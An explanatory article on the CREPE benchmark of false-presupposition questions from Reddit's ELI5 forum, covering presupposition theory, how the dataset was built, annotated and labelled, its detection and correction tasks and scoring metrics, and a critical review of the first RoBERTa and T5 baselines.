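# CREPE: a benchmark of false presuppositions in Reddit questions

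## What does CREPE ask a model to do?

CREPE (from "CorREction of PrEsupposition") is a benchmark for comparing question-answering systems. It contains 8,466 questions with reference labels and answers. The questions come from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them assume something untrue, and a system has to notice the untrue assumption, state it and correct it. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released the dataset in November 2022 and published it at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

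*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with a question about school physics. An ELI5 user asked how any action can happen if everything has an equal and opposite reaction, since the reaction should balance it out. The user has Newton's third law roughly right but wrongly assumes that both forces act on the same object. When a walker's foot pushes back on the ground, the ground pushes forward on the foot. One force acts on the ground and the other on the walker, so they don't cancel. CREPE stores the false assumption as a sentence ("The equal and opposite reaction applies to the same object") together with a correction, which states that the reaction applies to the other object and that only forces on the same object can cancel.

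### Presuppositions

A presupposition is something that a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. Philosophers of language have understood this in two ways. On the semantic view, a sentence presupposes whatever must hold for it to be either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) traces this view to Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson. For example, "The King of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king. Since it has none, the sentence is neither true nor false. Presuppositions of this kind come from particular words. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them, because of the word "stopped".

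On the pragmatic view, which Robert Stalnaker developed in the 1970s, people rather than sentences presuppose things. A presupposition is something that a person uttering a sentence would ordinarily assume is already in the common ground, the information that the parties to a conversation treat as shared. Stalnaker saw no conflict between this and the semantic notion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Presupposition*. Yu and colleagues adopt the pragmatic view, and their Newton example shows why they need it. No word in the question means "same object" or implies it by its grammar. The user almost states the doubt ("Isn't it balanced out by the opposite reaction?") but leaves the reason for it unstated. We can infer that the user holds the assumption because someone who did not hold it would have had no reason to ask.

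Other questions in the dataset state their assumptions more explicitly. One user asked what uses the space on a hard disk "that we're unable to use", given that a one-terabyte disk shows only about 930 gigabytes. The phrase presupposes that such space exists, but it doesn't. The two figures differ because one is calculated in multiples of 1,000 and the other in multiples of 1,024. A program with a list of trigger words might extract that presupposition, but it would find nothing in the Newton question.

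Under the pragmatic definition, people can disagree about what an asker had in mind, and Yu and colleagues concede that whether something is a presupposition is "inherently debatable". They therefore count a presupposition as false when the top comment, the most upvoted reply to the question, treats it as false.

### The reply that denies the question

The problem of how to respond to such questions is older than CREPE. S. Jerrold Kaplan took it up while designing programs that answer typed questions about a database. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), he argued that a question presupposes a statement when every direct answer to the question entails that statement. His example is "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" Any day given as an answer entails that John takes weekly lessons, so if he doesn't, no direct answer is correct. By asking, the questioner also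 shows that they believe he does, because a cooperative questioner leaves the respondent some correct answer to choose. A respondent who knows this belief is false but doesn't correct it has in effect confirmed it. Kaplan concluded that the respondent must deny the presupposition, which he called a "corrective indirect response".

The duty to correct a false presupposition also applies to questions that have a correct answer. Suppose that no department of a shop sells knives, and a customer asks which of the departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners. "None" is correct, but it leaves the customer believing that the shop sells knives. "No departments sell knives" is the better reply. Kaplan called giving the narrow, correct answer "stonewalling", and illustrated it with an imaginary session about a university course. The user asks which students failed in spring 1977 and learns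 that nobody did, then that nobody passed either. The user has to ask four questions to find out that the university did not run the course that term.

To avoid stonewalling, Kaplan's own program, CO-OP, broke any query that returned nothing into parts, looked each part up in the database, and reported the smallest part that also returned nothing, as in "I don't know of any linguistics courses." This simple method needed a database that settled what was true and a question whose wording showed what the user assumed, and a system tested on CREPE can't count on having either.

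Yu and colleagues still adopt the reply. Earlier classifications treated questions like the one about Newton as unanswerable. In the first version of their paper, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) object that one can answer such questions by stating the false presupposition and correcting it.

### What earlier datasets lacked

By 2022 several datasets included unanswerable questions, but "unanswerable" mostly meant that a given text did not contain the answer. The best known is SQuAD 2.0, for which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write more than 50,000 such questions. Each worker read a paragraph from an encyclopedia article and wrote up to five questions whose answers were not in it, making sure that it did contain a tempting wrong answer to each. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, a few words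 later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The worker asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", for which the Act is the tempting wrong answer. The question is sound because the treaty did have a name, but the paragraph doesn't give it.

Some SQuAD 2.0 questions do contain a falsehood. According to one passage, the extinction of the dinosaurs let the rainforest spread, and a worker asked "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" The worker made the error on purpose, by swapping in an opposite, rather than out of a real misunderstanding. In a hand-checked sample of 100 unanswerable questions, a fifth contained such a swap. The scoring also requires less than Kaplan did, because a system earns full marks on an unanswerable question by abstaining, without explaining what is wrong.

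Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, came much closer. They read 100 unanswerable "who", "what" and "where" questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, each paired with a Wikipedia page. In 30 of them, the cause was a presupposition that the page did not support. From this they estimated that about 21% of all the unanswerable questions in the dataset had the same cause. They also tested Kaplan's advice by having five raters compare possible replies to 100 such questions. The raters preferred a reply that named the failed presupposition to one that only said the question was unanswerable.

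Their criterion, however, was whether one Wikipedia page verified the presupposition, so a true assumption fails if the page does not mention it. Their example reply is therefore that the system "could not verify" the assumption, a weaker claim than that it is false. Yu and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the questions in Natural Questions contain a presupposition that is actually false, probably because the dataset's makers filtered the queries heavily. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), Asai and Choi sorted 800 unanswerable questions in six languages by cause. They put questions with false premises in a class of invalid items, along with queries too garbled to interpret.

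In CREPE, unlike these datasets, a presupposition counts as false if it contradicts general knowledge of the world rather than the contents of a supplied page. Its questions also come from people who wanted to know the answer. Yu and colleagues made this their first priority, reasoning that false presuppositions invented for a test would differ from the ones people actually hold. The Newton question supports this reasoning, because its mistake is a natural misreading of a true law, and a crowdworker with a paragraph and a few minutes would be unlikely to invent it.

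### Two tasks and two tracks

In the detection task, a system reads a question and decides whether it contains a false presupposition. Questions that CREPE labels as containing one are false-premise questions; the rest are sound questions. In the correction task, the system receives a false-premise question and must write both the false presupposition and its correction. Since the tasks run separately, a system that misses a false presupposition in detection can still attempt to correct it. Neither task requires answering sound questions, so a good score on CREPE is no evidence that a system answers them well.

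Each task has two tracks. In the main track, the system receives only the question and must find its own evidence. For the Newton question, it could use Wikipedia's article on Newton's laws of motion, which says that short paraphrases such as "action equals reaction" may have confused generations of students because action and reaction apply to different bodies. The system has to find that passage and recognize that it is relevant to the question. In the gold-comment track, the system also receives the top comment, which in this case explains that the forces act on different bodies and so do not cancel, so the task becomes reading comprehension. The gap between a system's scores on the two tracks therefore roughly measures how much having to search lowers its score.

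Systems in the main track may use any source except Reddit and Quora, because people ask similar questions on both sites. Yu and colleagues took the rule from *WebGPT*, in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer ELI5 questions by browsing the web. They removed both sites from its search results to stop it copying answers. The rule is even more important for CREPE because its labels are based on the top comment, which a system could read if it found the original thread. The rule restricts only what a system looks up and doesn't remove Reddit threads from a language model's training data. Nakano and colleagues went further and also blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or the reference answer.

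### Scoring

Yu and colleagues score detection by macro-F1 rather than accuracy, the share of questions a system labels correctly, because sound questions are far more common than false-premise ones. Of the 3,004 questions in CREPE's test set, 2,253 are sound and 751 are false-premise questions, so a program that always answered "sound" would be 75% accurate.

F1 is a score for one label at a time, and it combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the system's uses of a label that are correct. Recall is the share of the questions deserving that label that receive it. The formula is

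F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which stays low unless both quantities are reasonably high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so the 751 false-premise questions carry as much weight as the 2,253 sound ones.

A program that always answers "sound" has a precision of 2,253/3,004, or 0.75, and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75 = 0.857. Its F1 on the false-premise label is 0 because it never identifies a false-premise question. The average is 0.429, which Yu and colleagues report as 42.9 on a scale of 100. A program that always answers "false premise" has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Its F1 on the other label is 0, so it scores 20.0. Random guessing scores higher than either program, at 47.8 in their run, because it identifies some questions of each kind.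 A macro-F1 in the high forties is therefore no better than random guessing, even though random guessing is right only half the time and always answering "sound" is right three-quarters of the time.

Written corrections are harder to grade, since many different sentences can make the same point. Two of the automatic scores count shared words:

- Unigram F1 applies the formula above to single words, with precision as the share of the system's words that occur in the reference sentence and recall as the share of the reference's words that the system produced.
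- BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises output that is too short.

Neither score measures whether a sentence is correct. Suppose a system is asked for the false presupposition in the Newton question and writes "The equal and opposite reaction applies to the other object." That statement is true, the opposite of what the task requires, but it shares nine of its ten words with the reference. Its unigram F1 would be 0.9 and its BLEU score above 0.7. A third automatic measure, SentBERT, compares numerical representations of whole sentences and depends less on exact wording, but Yu and colleagues caution that it too can give unsatisfactory output a high score.

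In CREPE, human raters scored 200 test items from 0 to 3 on four criteria: whether the text is fluent, whether the presupposition is both in the question and false, whether the correction gives some justification, and whether the presupposition and correction contradict each other. Kaplan did not require justification, so he would have accepted "It is not the case that the reaction applies to the same object" as a correction, but in CREPE it gets a low score for justification.

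Researchers using CREPE in 2026 tend to have a language model grade whole replies. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) ask the model to either answer the question or identify and correct its false presupposition, in a single response. Their judge gives a reply to a false-premise question 1 point if it ignores or reinforces the presupposition and 5 if it clearly identifies the error and explains why it is wrong. The judge reverses the scale for sound questions, giving 1 point to a needless correction. *SPINE* (2026) puts 100 CREPE questions, with their presuppositions and corrections word for word, into conversations where a user keeps pushing back. After every turn, the judge checks whether the model has started asserting the false presupposition in its own voice and whether the reply still includes the correct fact.

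## How were the questions labelled, and what does the 25% figure mean?

CREPE's labels follow the top comment, so they record how Reddit users responded to a question. Nobody asked the original users what they meant, and the annotators did not check whether the comments were right. The 25% figure therefore depends on which questions and replies went into the dataset.

### Choosing the questions

Yu and colleagues largely followed the procedure that Angela Fan and colleagues used in 2019 to build a dataset from ELI5. They required more upvotes, kept only the top comment for each question, and removed any question containing a word from a list of toxic terms. They allowed "hell" and "damn", which people often use as interjections.

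CREPE divides its questions by date. The 3,462 labelled training questions date from 2018, the 2,000 development questions (for tuning a system before its final test) from January to June 2019, and the 3,004 test questions from July to December 2019. Another 196,385 questions from 2011 to 2018 have their top comments but no labels. The split imitates real use, where a system has to handle questions that people ask after it was trained.

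ELI5 users often repeat questions, so a system might score well just by remembering old ones. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues reported in 2021 that 81% of the validation questions in the original ELI5 dataset paraphrased a training question. Yu and colleagues compared each of 104 validation questions with the seven most similar training questions and judged that only 23% had a paraphrase. They used a stricter standard because questions about the same subject can make different assumptions. For example, one user asked how the body integrates transfused blood when the donor's red cells carry different DNA. A similar training question asks how a transfusion changes the DNA from blood. On their reading, only the first assumes that transfused red cells carry DNA, which mature human red cells don't.

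### From a comment to a label

Yu and colleagues labelled 20 questions themselves and used them to test potential annotators. They kept 30 workers who could spot a false presupposition and write it down well. A worker read a question with its top comment and discarded the pair if it was subjective, uninformative or too dependent on personal experience. Otherwise, the worker decided whether the comment pointed out a wrong assumption, explicit or implicit. If it did, the worker wrote the assumption and its correction as short declarative sentences, keeping to the question's wording where possible.

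In one practice example, a user asks why doctors advise against drinking alcohol with antibiotics like clarithromycin. A commenter explains that certain antibiotics, such as metronidazole, can react badly with alcohol, but others generally don't. The model answer gives the question's assumption as "Alcohol has a bad effect when consumed with any antibiotics." The commenter never says the user is wrong, so the worker has to notice that the reply contradicts this assumption.

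In the test, workers were also told to assume that the response was always correct, and to expect it to point out a wrong assumption in 30–40% of cases. The first instruction meant that they judged whether the response disputed an assumption, rather than whether the assumption was false. The second may have made them more likely to find false presuppositions, although the final share of 25% was below that range.

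Relying on the top-voted comment meant that annotators didn't have to establish the truth about power grids, Damascus steel and insect lifespans themselves, which would have required expensive web searches and might still have missed the relevant fact. Comments on ELI5 often come from people who know the subject, and Yu and colleagues reason that the one with the most votes is likely to be correct and thorough enough to convince the asker. They also take the votes as evidence that the asker held the assumption. If a comment that attributes a mistake to the asker gets the most votes, other users with similar background knowledge presumably read the question the same way.

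This reasoning is plausible for most questions, but two cases from Yu and colleagues' analysis show how it can fail. One user asked how alcohol affects blood sugar in people with diabetes. The top commenter, who wore a glucose monitor, replied that straight alcohol had no noticeable effect on them. CREPE labels the question as having a false premise because of this one person's experience, although Wikipedia says that alcohol first raises blood sugar and later tends to lower it. Another user asked why nobody uses helicopters to rescue hikers from Mount Everest. The top comment explained that the air is too thin, so CREPE labels the question as sound. But Wikipedia describes helicopters flying there, and Yu and colleagues accept that helicopters do rescue people. They don't count either label as an annotation error, because the annotators saw only the comment and read it correctly.

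### How far the annotators agreed

Two annotators labelled each question independently, and Yu and colleagues dropped the question if either annotator discarded it. Their paper gives two accounts of how disagreements were resolved. According to the main text, a third annotator labelled the question and the majority label was used. According to the appendix, two validators, chosen for their grasp of false presuppositions and familiarity with Reddit, judged the competing annotations, and a third validator joined only if those two disagreed.

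The first two annotators agreed on 75% of questions. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who label at random will sometimes choose the same label. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Chance agreement is high when one label is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each labelled a random 26% of the questions as having false premises would agree on 0.26² + 0.74², or about 62% of them. Yu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.43, which they describe as moderate.

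The two figures also allow a rough reconstruction of the first round. An agreement of 0.75 and a kappa of 0.43 imply a chance agreement of about 0.56. If the calculation used only the two labels, annotators must have chosen "false premise" about a third of the time, within the 30–40% they had been told to expect. Both annotators would then have chosen it for about 20% of questions, and only one for another 25%. Counting only the questions where both chose it would have given a headline figure of about 20%, and counting those where at least one did would have given 45%. The published figure is between the two because the later judges upheld the false-premise label in roughly a quarter of the disputes.

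Many of these disputes have no obvious right answer. One user asked how executives can sit on the boards of several Fortune 500 companies. The top commenter replied that a board meets only occasionally and doesn't handle day-to-day business as a chief executive does. This reply corrects the user if they thought that directors run the company daily, and otherwise simply answers the question. A few training questions carry both labels in the released data, and Wang and colleagues left those out of their 2026 experiments.

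### What the askers got wrong

Yu and colleagues sorted a random sample of 50 false-premise questions from the development set by the kind of mistake.

| Type | Share | What the user asked | What the user assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False predicate | 30% | How power plants store current | Power plants store current |
| False property | 22% | How martial artists punch a cement block without breaking a hand | The blocks are strong |
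| False causal link | 22% | Why modern technology can't reproduce Roman concrete or Damascus steel | The obstacle is a lack of technology |
| False clause | 14% | Why saunas don't burn people if water has to be at 100 degrees to become steam | Water has to be at 100 degrees to be steam |
| False existence | 6% | What uses the missing 70 gigabytes on a one-terabyte disk | 70 gigabytes of the disk are unusable |
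| Exceptions | 4% | How insects survive winter with such short lives | All insects have short lives |
| Annotation error | 2% | Why we can't make plastic decompose faster | Nothing false |

The ranking is uncertain because the sample has only 50 questions and the first two rows differ by only four. The sample does show that many of the mistakes are hard to see in the wording. The sauna question states its error outright in an "if" clause. The question about ancient crafts is harder, because people really can't reproduce some of them exactly. According to the top comment, this is because the recipes are lost, so the error is in the explanation that the user seems to have in mind. The Newton question is of the same type. Yu and colleagues describe false properties and false causal links, which together make up 44% of the sample, as implicit. They admit that an asker could often deny having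 assumed a false property. They defend these labels by inferring the assumption from the fact that the user asked at all, as in the Newton question.

The comments tend to be more direct than the questions. In 68% of the sample, the comment contained a cue that the commenter was rejecting something, usually a negation, but sometimes a word such as "actually" or a sentence such as "You are mistaken". Most of these cues came in the first sentence. In the other 32%, annotators had to work out the conflict themselves. The comment on the disk question, for example, only explains the two units of measurement and shows the arithmetic.

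### A quarter of which questions?

The annotators found 907 false-premise questions in the training set (26.2%), 544 in the development set (27.2%) and 751 in the test set (25.0%). The total is 2,202 out of 8,466, or 26.0%. The rate varied little over two years of posts, so it is stable for questions selected and labelled in this way.

The 25% figure covers only factual questions from a single forum that had enough upvotes, had a sufficiently popular reply and passed the toxicity filter. Yu and colleagues describe it more broadly, as the share of questions "posted on Reddit". The filters could have raised or lowered the rate. Readers may upvote questions that pose an intriguing puzzle, and some puzzles exist only because the asker has made a mistake. But readers may also ignore questions that seem confused. The rate among unpopular questions would show which effect was stronger, but Yu and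 colleagues don't report it.

Another count from the same forum was far lower, at about 10%. For *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, a study of how people organise long answers, Xu, Li and Choi (2022) first had crowdworkers screen out unsuitable pairs of questions and answers. About 10% of 1,035 ELI5 answers rejected a presupposition of the question. Under the study's guidelines, a reply counted towards this figure only if it rejected the assumption and didn't go on to answer the question. In one example that they treated as a normal answer, a user asks how chlorine in tap water can kill microorganisms but not the cells in our bodies. The reply says that chlorine does kill body cells at high enough concentrations, then explains why the amount in tap water doesn't.

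Yu and colleagues attribute the whole gap to such partial rejections, which CREPE includes. If so, well over half of CREPE's false-premise questions have a top comment that both corrects the asker and answers the question. That is possible, but they don't report a count, and the two studies differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues excluded answers of fewer than three or more than 15 sentences. This removed 42% of the ELI5 answers and could have excluded short replies that simply deny the premise. Their annotators also had difficulty identifying rejected presuppositions in human-written answers, with a kappa of only 0.33.

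The rate also seems to depend on who replies. Xu and colleagues examined 100 answers to ELI5 questions from the WebGPT project, written by trained annotators who had searched the web, and found none that rejected a presupposition. At the rate seen in the Reddit replies, about ten should have done so. The WebGPT annotators were asked to compose an answer from documents, whereas Reddit users are free to say that a question makes no sense. If CREPE's labels had come from answers like the WebGPT ones, its share of false-premise questions might have been much lower.

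Search queries give lower figures too. Xu and colleagues found rejected presuppositions in 2% of the 263 pairs they screened from Natural Questions, which fits Yu and colleagues' estimate of under 5%.

The best available estimate for questions to chatbots comes from Wang and colleagues, who sampled messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a collection of a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. One researcher labelled 100 of them, skipping any that were not in English, were not really questions or could not be judged without specialist knowledge. About 13 of the 100 were false-premise questions. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Second annotators also disagreed with the first on 15 of the 100 labels. Skipping specialist questions may have lowered the rate, and Wang and colleagues expect a higher one in fields such as medicine and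 law, where lay users know less. Still, 13% is a better guide than 25% to the rate for a general chatbot, because it comes from messages to a chatbot that were not selected by votes.

Yu and colleagues also claim that 25% of questions in research papers, scientific reviews and social media contain false presuppositions. The figure for research papers comes from QASPER, a dataset of questions that specialists in language processing asked about papers in their field. Yu and colleagues drew 50 questions that QASPER marks as unanswerable, found that two had answers, and judged that a quarter of the other 48 contained a false presupposition. For example, one person asked why a paper had used recurrent networks instead of transformers, but the paper had also used BERT, which is a transformer. Yu and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound because spotting false presuppositions takes expertise, but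 the figure covers only unanswerable questions. The share of all QASPER questions would be lower unless the answerable ones contained false presuppositions just as often.

The paper gives no evidence for its claim about scientific reviews and social media. The first version refers readers to a later section for a discussion of both, but that section covers only QASPER. The published version repeats the claim and cites a dataset of peer reviews and a dataset about social bias, but doesn't explain how anyone counted questions or presuppositions in either.

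### How well people reproduce the labels

Yu and colleagues also had two people attempt the detection task, on 186 questions for each track. When shown the top comment and told to treat it as true, they reached a macro-F1 of 85.1 on the test set, which Yu and colleagues treat as the upper bound for a model. A score below 100 is expected even though these people had the same evidence as the annotators, because the annotators themselves agreed only moderately.

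Without the comment, the two people searched the web under the main track's rules, and their score fell to 70.9. Yu and colleagues analysed 44 errors from this condition. If those are all the errors on the 186 questions, which would fit the score, the two people were right 76% of the time. That is only slightly higher than the 75% accuracy of always answering "sound" on the test set.

Only ten of the 44 errors were plain mistakes by the people taking the test. In five (11.4%) they failed to find the evidence, and in another five they chose the wrong label. The largest group, 15 errors (34.1%), came from ambiguity. For example, one user asked why hydrogen is so common on Earth and helium so rare. The question has a false presupposition if the user meant hydrogen gas, which is rare on Earth, but not if they meant hydrogen atoms, which are abundant in water. The top commenter assumed the user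 meant atoms, but someone who sees only the question can't know that.

Ten more errors (22.7%) arose because sources on the web contradicted each other. For example, one user asked why 78% of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck". A news report from January 2019 gives that figure, but one from June 2022 gives 58%. The 78% figure may have been current when the user asked, and someone checking it three years later would have found a different one.

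Yu and colleagues concluded that CREPE's label was wrong in five cases (11.4%). They also found wrong labels in 8% of the errors they sampled from one of their models. Both rates come from answers that conflicted with the labels. Wrong labels are more common among such answers, so the rate across the whole dataset is probably lower.

The last four errors (9.1%) were about whether a false assumption was worth correcting. For a question about why things look darker when wet, one person found that some things look darker when dry, and marked the question as having a false presupposition. The top comment ignored the exceptions and explained the effect, which is presumably what the user wanted. Yet the insect question was labelled as having a false presupposition because its top comment mentioned that some insects live longer. Yu and colleagues suggest that future work might stop treating detection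 as a choice between two labels.

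## How did the first models do?

In 2022, Yu and colleagues tested two kinds of language model on CREPE. They trained classifiers for detection using RoBERTa, a 2019 model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and used T5 to generate corrections. Both models have a few hundred million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The best classifier that had to retrieve its own evidence reached a macro-F1 of 67.1, barely better than a classifier given only the question. The written corrections did worse, with human raters giving the main-track ones an average of 0.6 out of 3.

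### Detection from the question or the comment

| What the classifier used | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the most similar training question | 56.2 | 54.1 |
| Question only | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| Top comment only | 68.9 | 68.6 |
| Question and top comment | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Question and Wikipedia passages | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Question and Wikipedia passages, with self-labelling | 69.1 | 67.1 |

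The simplest method in the table involves no training on CREPE. It copies the label of the training question most similar to the test question. It scores 54.1, only six points above random guessing, and Yu and colleagues conclude that few test questions repeat training questions closely enough to reveal the label.

The question-only classifier did much better, with a macro-F1 of 66.9, although it couldn't look anything up. In the first version of their paper, Yu and colleagues attributed this to bias in the questions, meaning that false-premise questions tend to differ from sound ones in ways a reader can see without knowing the answer. Vocabulary accounts for some of the difference. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of CREPE questions, ignoring their order, and it reached an AUROC of 0.59 on a balanced sample. AUROC is the probability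 that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen false-premise question above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0.59 is a weak signal. This score can't be compared directly with RoBERTa's macro-F1, which is on a different scale. But RoBERTa can also use word order and facts it learned from its original training text, and it probably used both.

A classifier that read only the top comment scored 68.6. This is low given how many commenters openly contradict the asker, presumably because commenters also write "not" and "actually" when answering questions without false presuppositions. When the classifier read both the question and the comment, it could compare what the asker assumed with what the commenter said, and its score rose to 75.6.

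Yu and colleagues also tried two classifiers trained only on older datasets, not on CREPE. One was trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. Given the question and the comment, they scored 54.2 and 58.2. Part of the difficulty may be that a question like the one about Newton never asserts its false assumption, so the comment doesn't directly contradict any sentence in it.

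### Adding Wikipedia

In the main track, the classifier had to do without the comment. Yu and colleagues gave it passages from a copy of English Wikipedia dated August 2019. The system worked in four steps:

1. A search model called c-REALM turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers) and picks the five Wikipedia passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with it.
2. RoBERTa reads the question together with each passage separately, and produces one vector for each of the five pairs.
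3. The system combines the five vectors by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position. For example, max-pooling (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1) gives (0.7, 0.9).
4. A small final network turns the combined vector into two scores, one for each label, and a softmax function converts these into probabilities.

Max-pooling suits the task because one good passage should be enough to show that a presupposition is false, and it keeps a strong signal from that passage even if the other four are useless.

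The search model came from Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They had no list of the right Wikipedia passages for ELI5 questions, so they trained c-REALM on the Reddit answers instead. For a question vector q and the vector a of its own answer, training minimises

loss = −log [ exp(q · a) / Σ exp(q · a′) ]

where the sum runs over all the answers in a batch of 12,288. The loss is small when the question is closer to its own answer than to other people's. Krishna and colleagues reasoned that Wikipedia paragraphs are about as long as Reddit answers, so a model that had learned to match questions with answers could also match them with paragraphs.

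The search model was among the best for ELI5 at the time, but its top five results included only about a quarter of the Wikipedia articles that annotators had identified as supporting an answer. Krishna and colleagues also found that the passages hardly affected the answers their own system wrote. When they replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, volunteers comparing the two sets of answers had no clear preference. With one setting of the text generator, 40% of judgements favoured the answers written with retrieved passages and 33% favoured those written with random ones. With another setting, the figures were 31% and 37%. Krishna and colleagues recommended that later researchers run the same check.

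Yu and colleagues don't report a test with random passages, but their question-only classifier serves much the same purpose. Adding Wikipedia passages lowered the score by 0.6 points on the test set and raised it by 0.6 on the development set. They trained each classifier from five random starting points and reported only the best result, without the spread, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. They say they used the large version of RoBERTa for the classifiers that read the comment, but don't give a size for the question-only and Wikipedia classifiers, so the comparison may not be exact. Even so, there is no sign that retrieval helped. In the first version of the paper, they call the two scores "very close". In the published version, they omit this remark and list the question-only classifier under the gold-comment track, although it never sees a comment, which makes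 the comparison easy to miss.

Yu and colleagues tried to make up for the small training set with self-labelling. They ran their best classifier, which uses both the question and the comment, on CREPE's unlabelled questions and treated its predictions as labels. Then they trained the Wikipedia classifier on the predicted and human labels together. The finished system still worked without comments, since they were used only to make the labels.

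Adding examples with guessed labels made the training set more than 50 times larger and raised the test score by 0.8 points, to 67.1. Many of the guessed labels must have been wrong, since the classifier that supplied them scored only 75.6, but the small gain suggests that a shortage of examples was not the main problem. The final score is 0.2 points higher than that of the question-only classifier, which had no extra data. Yu and colleagues don't report a question-only classifier trained on the guessed labels, so the difference may come entirely from the extra data rather than from Wikipedia.

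### How poor is 67.1?

People who saw the top comment scored 85.1, 18 points higher than the model. People who searched the web without seeing the comment scored 70.9, only 4 points higher, and chance alone could produce a gap that small because each human score comes from just 186 questions. So the model, a small one from 2019, was close to human performance at predicting CREPE's labels without the comment. It did this differently from people, since it was trained on thousands of labelled examples and its search helped little or not at all.

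The 18-point gap also has two parts. Giving the classifier the comment instead of Wikipedia passages raised its score by 8.5 points, and people reading the same comments scored another 9.5 points higher. Yu and colleagues emphasise the first part and call it a "retrieval bottleneck", but by these figures reading was at least as large a problem as searching. Even a perfect search engine may not recover all of the 8.5 points, because an encyclopedia can't settle whether someone asking about hydrogen meant atoms or gas.

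The paper's main evidence for the bottleneck is an analysis of the Wikipedia classifier's mistakes on the development set. It covers 50 false negatives (false-premise questions that the classifier labeled sound) and 50 false positives (sound questions that it labeled false-premise).

CREPE attributes most of the false negatives to retrieval, but it gives two versions of the figures. In the main text, the search found nothing on the right topic in 42% of cases, passages on the topic that didn't bear on the false presupposition in 32%, and only indirect evidence in 12%. The table in the appendix gives 32%, 40% and 12%. The totals are close, at 86% and 84%, but the order of the two main causes is reversed. The order matters for improving the system, because a better search model could find the right topic more often, but if the passages are already on topic, Wikipedia may not mention the misconception.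 The appendix's discussion fits its table, as it describes a search that often found the right topic but not enough information about the presupposition.

Yu and colleagues accept that the 12% could count as reading failures, since a better classifier might have drawn the right conclusion from indirect evidence. Without those cases, retrieval accounts for a little under three-quarters of the false negatives. The table's categories also overlap, so its percentages for false negatives add up to 108.

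Failed retrieval accounted for a smaller share of the false positives, 46%. In another 34%, the classifier had direct evidence and still chose the wrong label. Yu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because confirming a true presupposition takes a more exhaustive search than noticing a false one, but that should make failed searches more common among the sound questions. A simpler explanation is that about three-quarters of the training questions were sound, so a classifier that finds nothing useful will tend to answer "sound". It will then get most sound questions right by default and the false-premise ones wrong.

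Finding a relevant passage sometimes lowered the score. For the question about helicopters on Everest, c-REALM found a passage that contradicted the top comment. The classifier's answer agreed with the passage and was therefore counted as an error. Conflicts between the retrieved passages and the comment contributed to 10% of the false positives and 4% of the false negatives.

Searching and reading are both part of checking whether a presupposition is true. Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that this check was still the weak point of much newer systems, though they measured it on other datasets.

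### Writing the correction

For the correction task, Yu and colleagues trained two versions of T5-base. The "dedicated" version consists of two separate models, one that writes the false presupposition and one that writes the correction. The "unified" version is a single model trained to do both as one task. To make the presuppositions resemble corrections, they put "It is not the case that" in front of each one in the training data. For example, "The phases of the moon are due to the Earth's shadow" became "It is not the case that the phases of the moon are due to ..." To get a presupposition from the trained model, they forced its output to begin with those six words and kept only what came after them. For a correction, they didn't constrain how the output began.

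In the gold-comment track, both versions read the question and the comment. In the main track, they read the question and five Wikipedia passages using Fusion-in-Decoder, a design Izacard and Grave introduced in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020). The encoder, which reads the text, processes each passage separately alongside the question. The decoder, which writes the output, then uses all the encoded passages together.

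For comparison, Yu and colleagues scored a method that copied the question as the presupposition and the whole comment as the correction. The table gives the test results for corrections, with human ratings from 0 to 3.

| Source of the correction | Unigram F1 | SentBERT | Rating for correction | Rating for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied comment | 27.0 | 70.9 | not rated | not rated |
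| Dedicated, with comment | 38.0 | 75.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Unified, with comment | 31.4 | 74.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Dedicated, with Wikipedia | 24.9 | 65.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Unified, with Wikipedia | 28.4 | 68.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Human annotators | not scored | not scored | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The text of CREPE contradicts these results in two places. CREPE says that all the models beat copying, but the dedicated main-track model scored 24.9 for its corrections against 27.0 for the copied comment, and both main-track models did worse than copying on SentBERT. CREPE also says that the gap between the tracks is larger for presuppositions than for corrections. But the best unigram F1 for presuppositions was only about 3 points lower without the comment (46.3 against 49.2), while for corrections it was almost 10 points lower (28.4 against 38.0). The larger gap for corrections makes sense, because a model can often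 take the presupposition from the wording of the question but has to get the correction from somewhere else.

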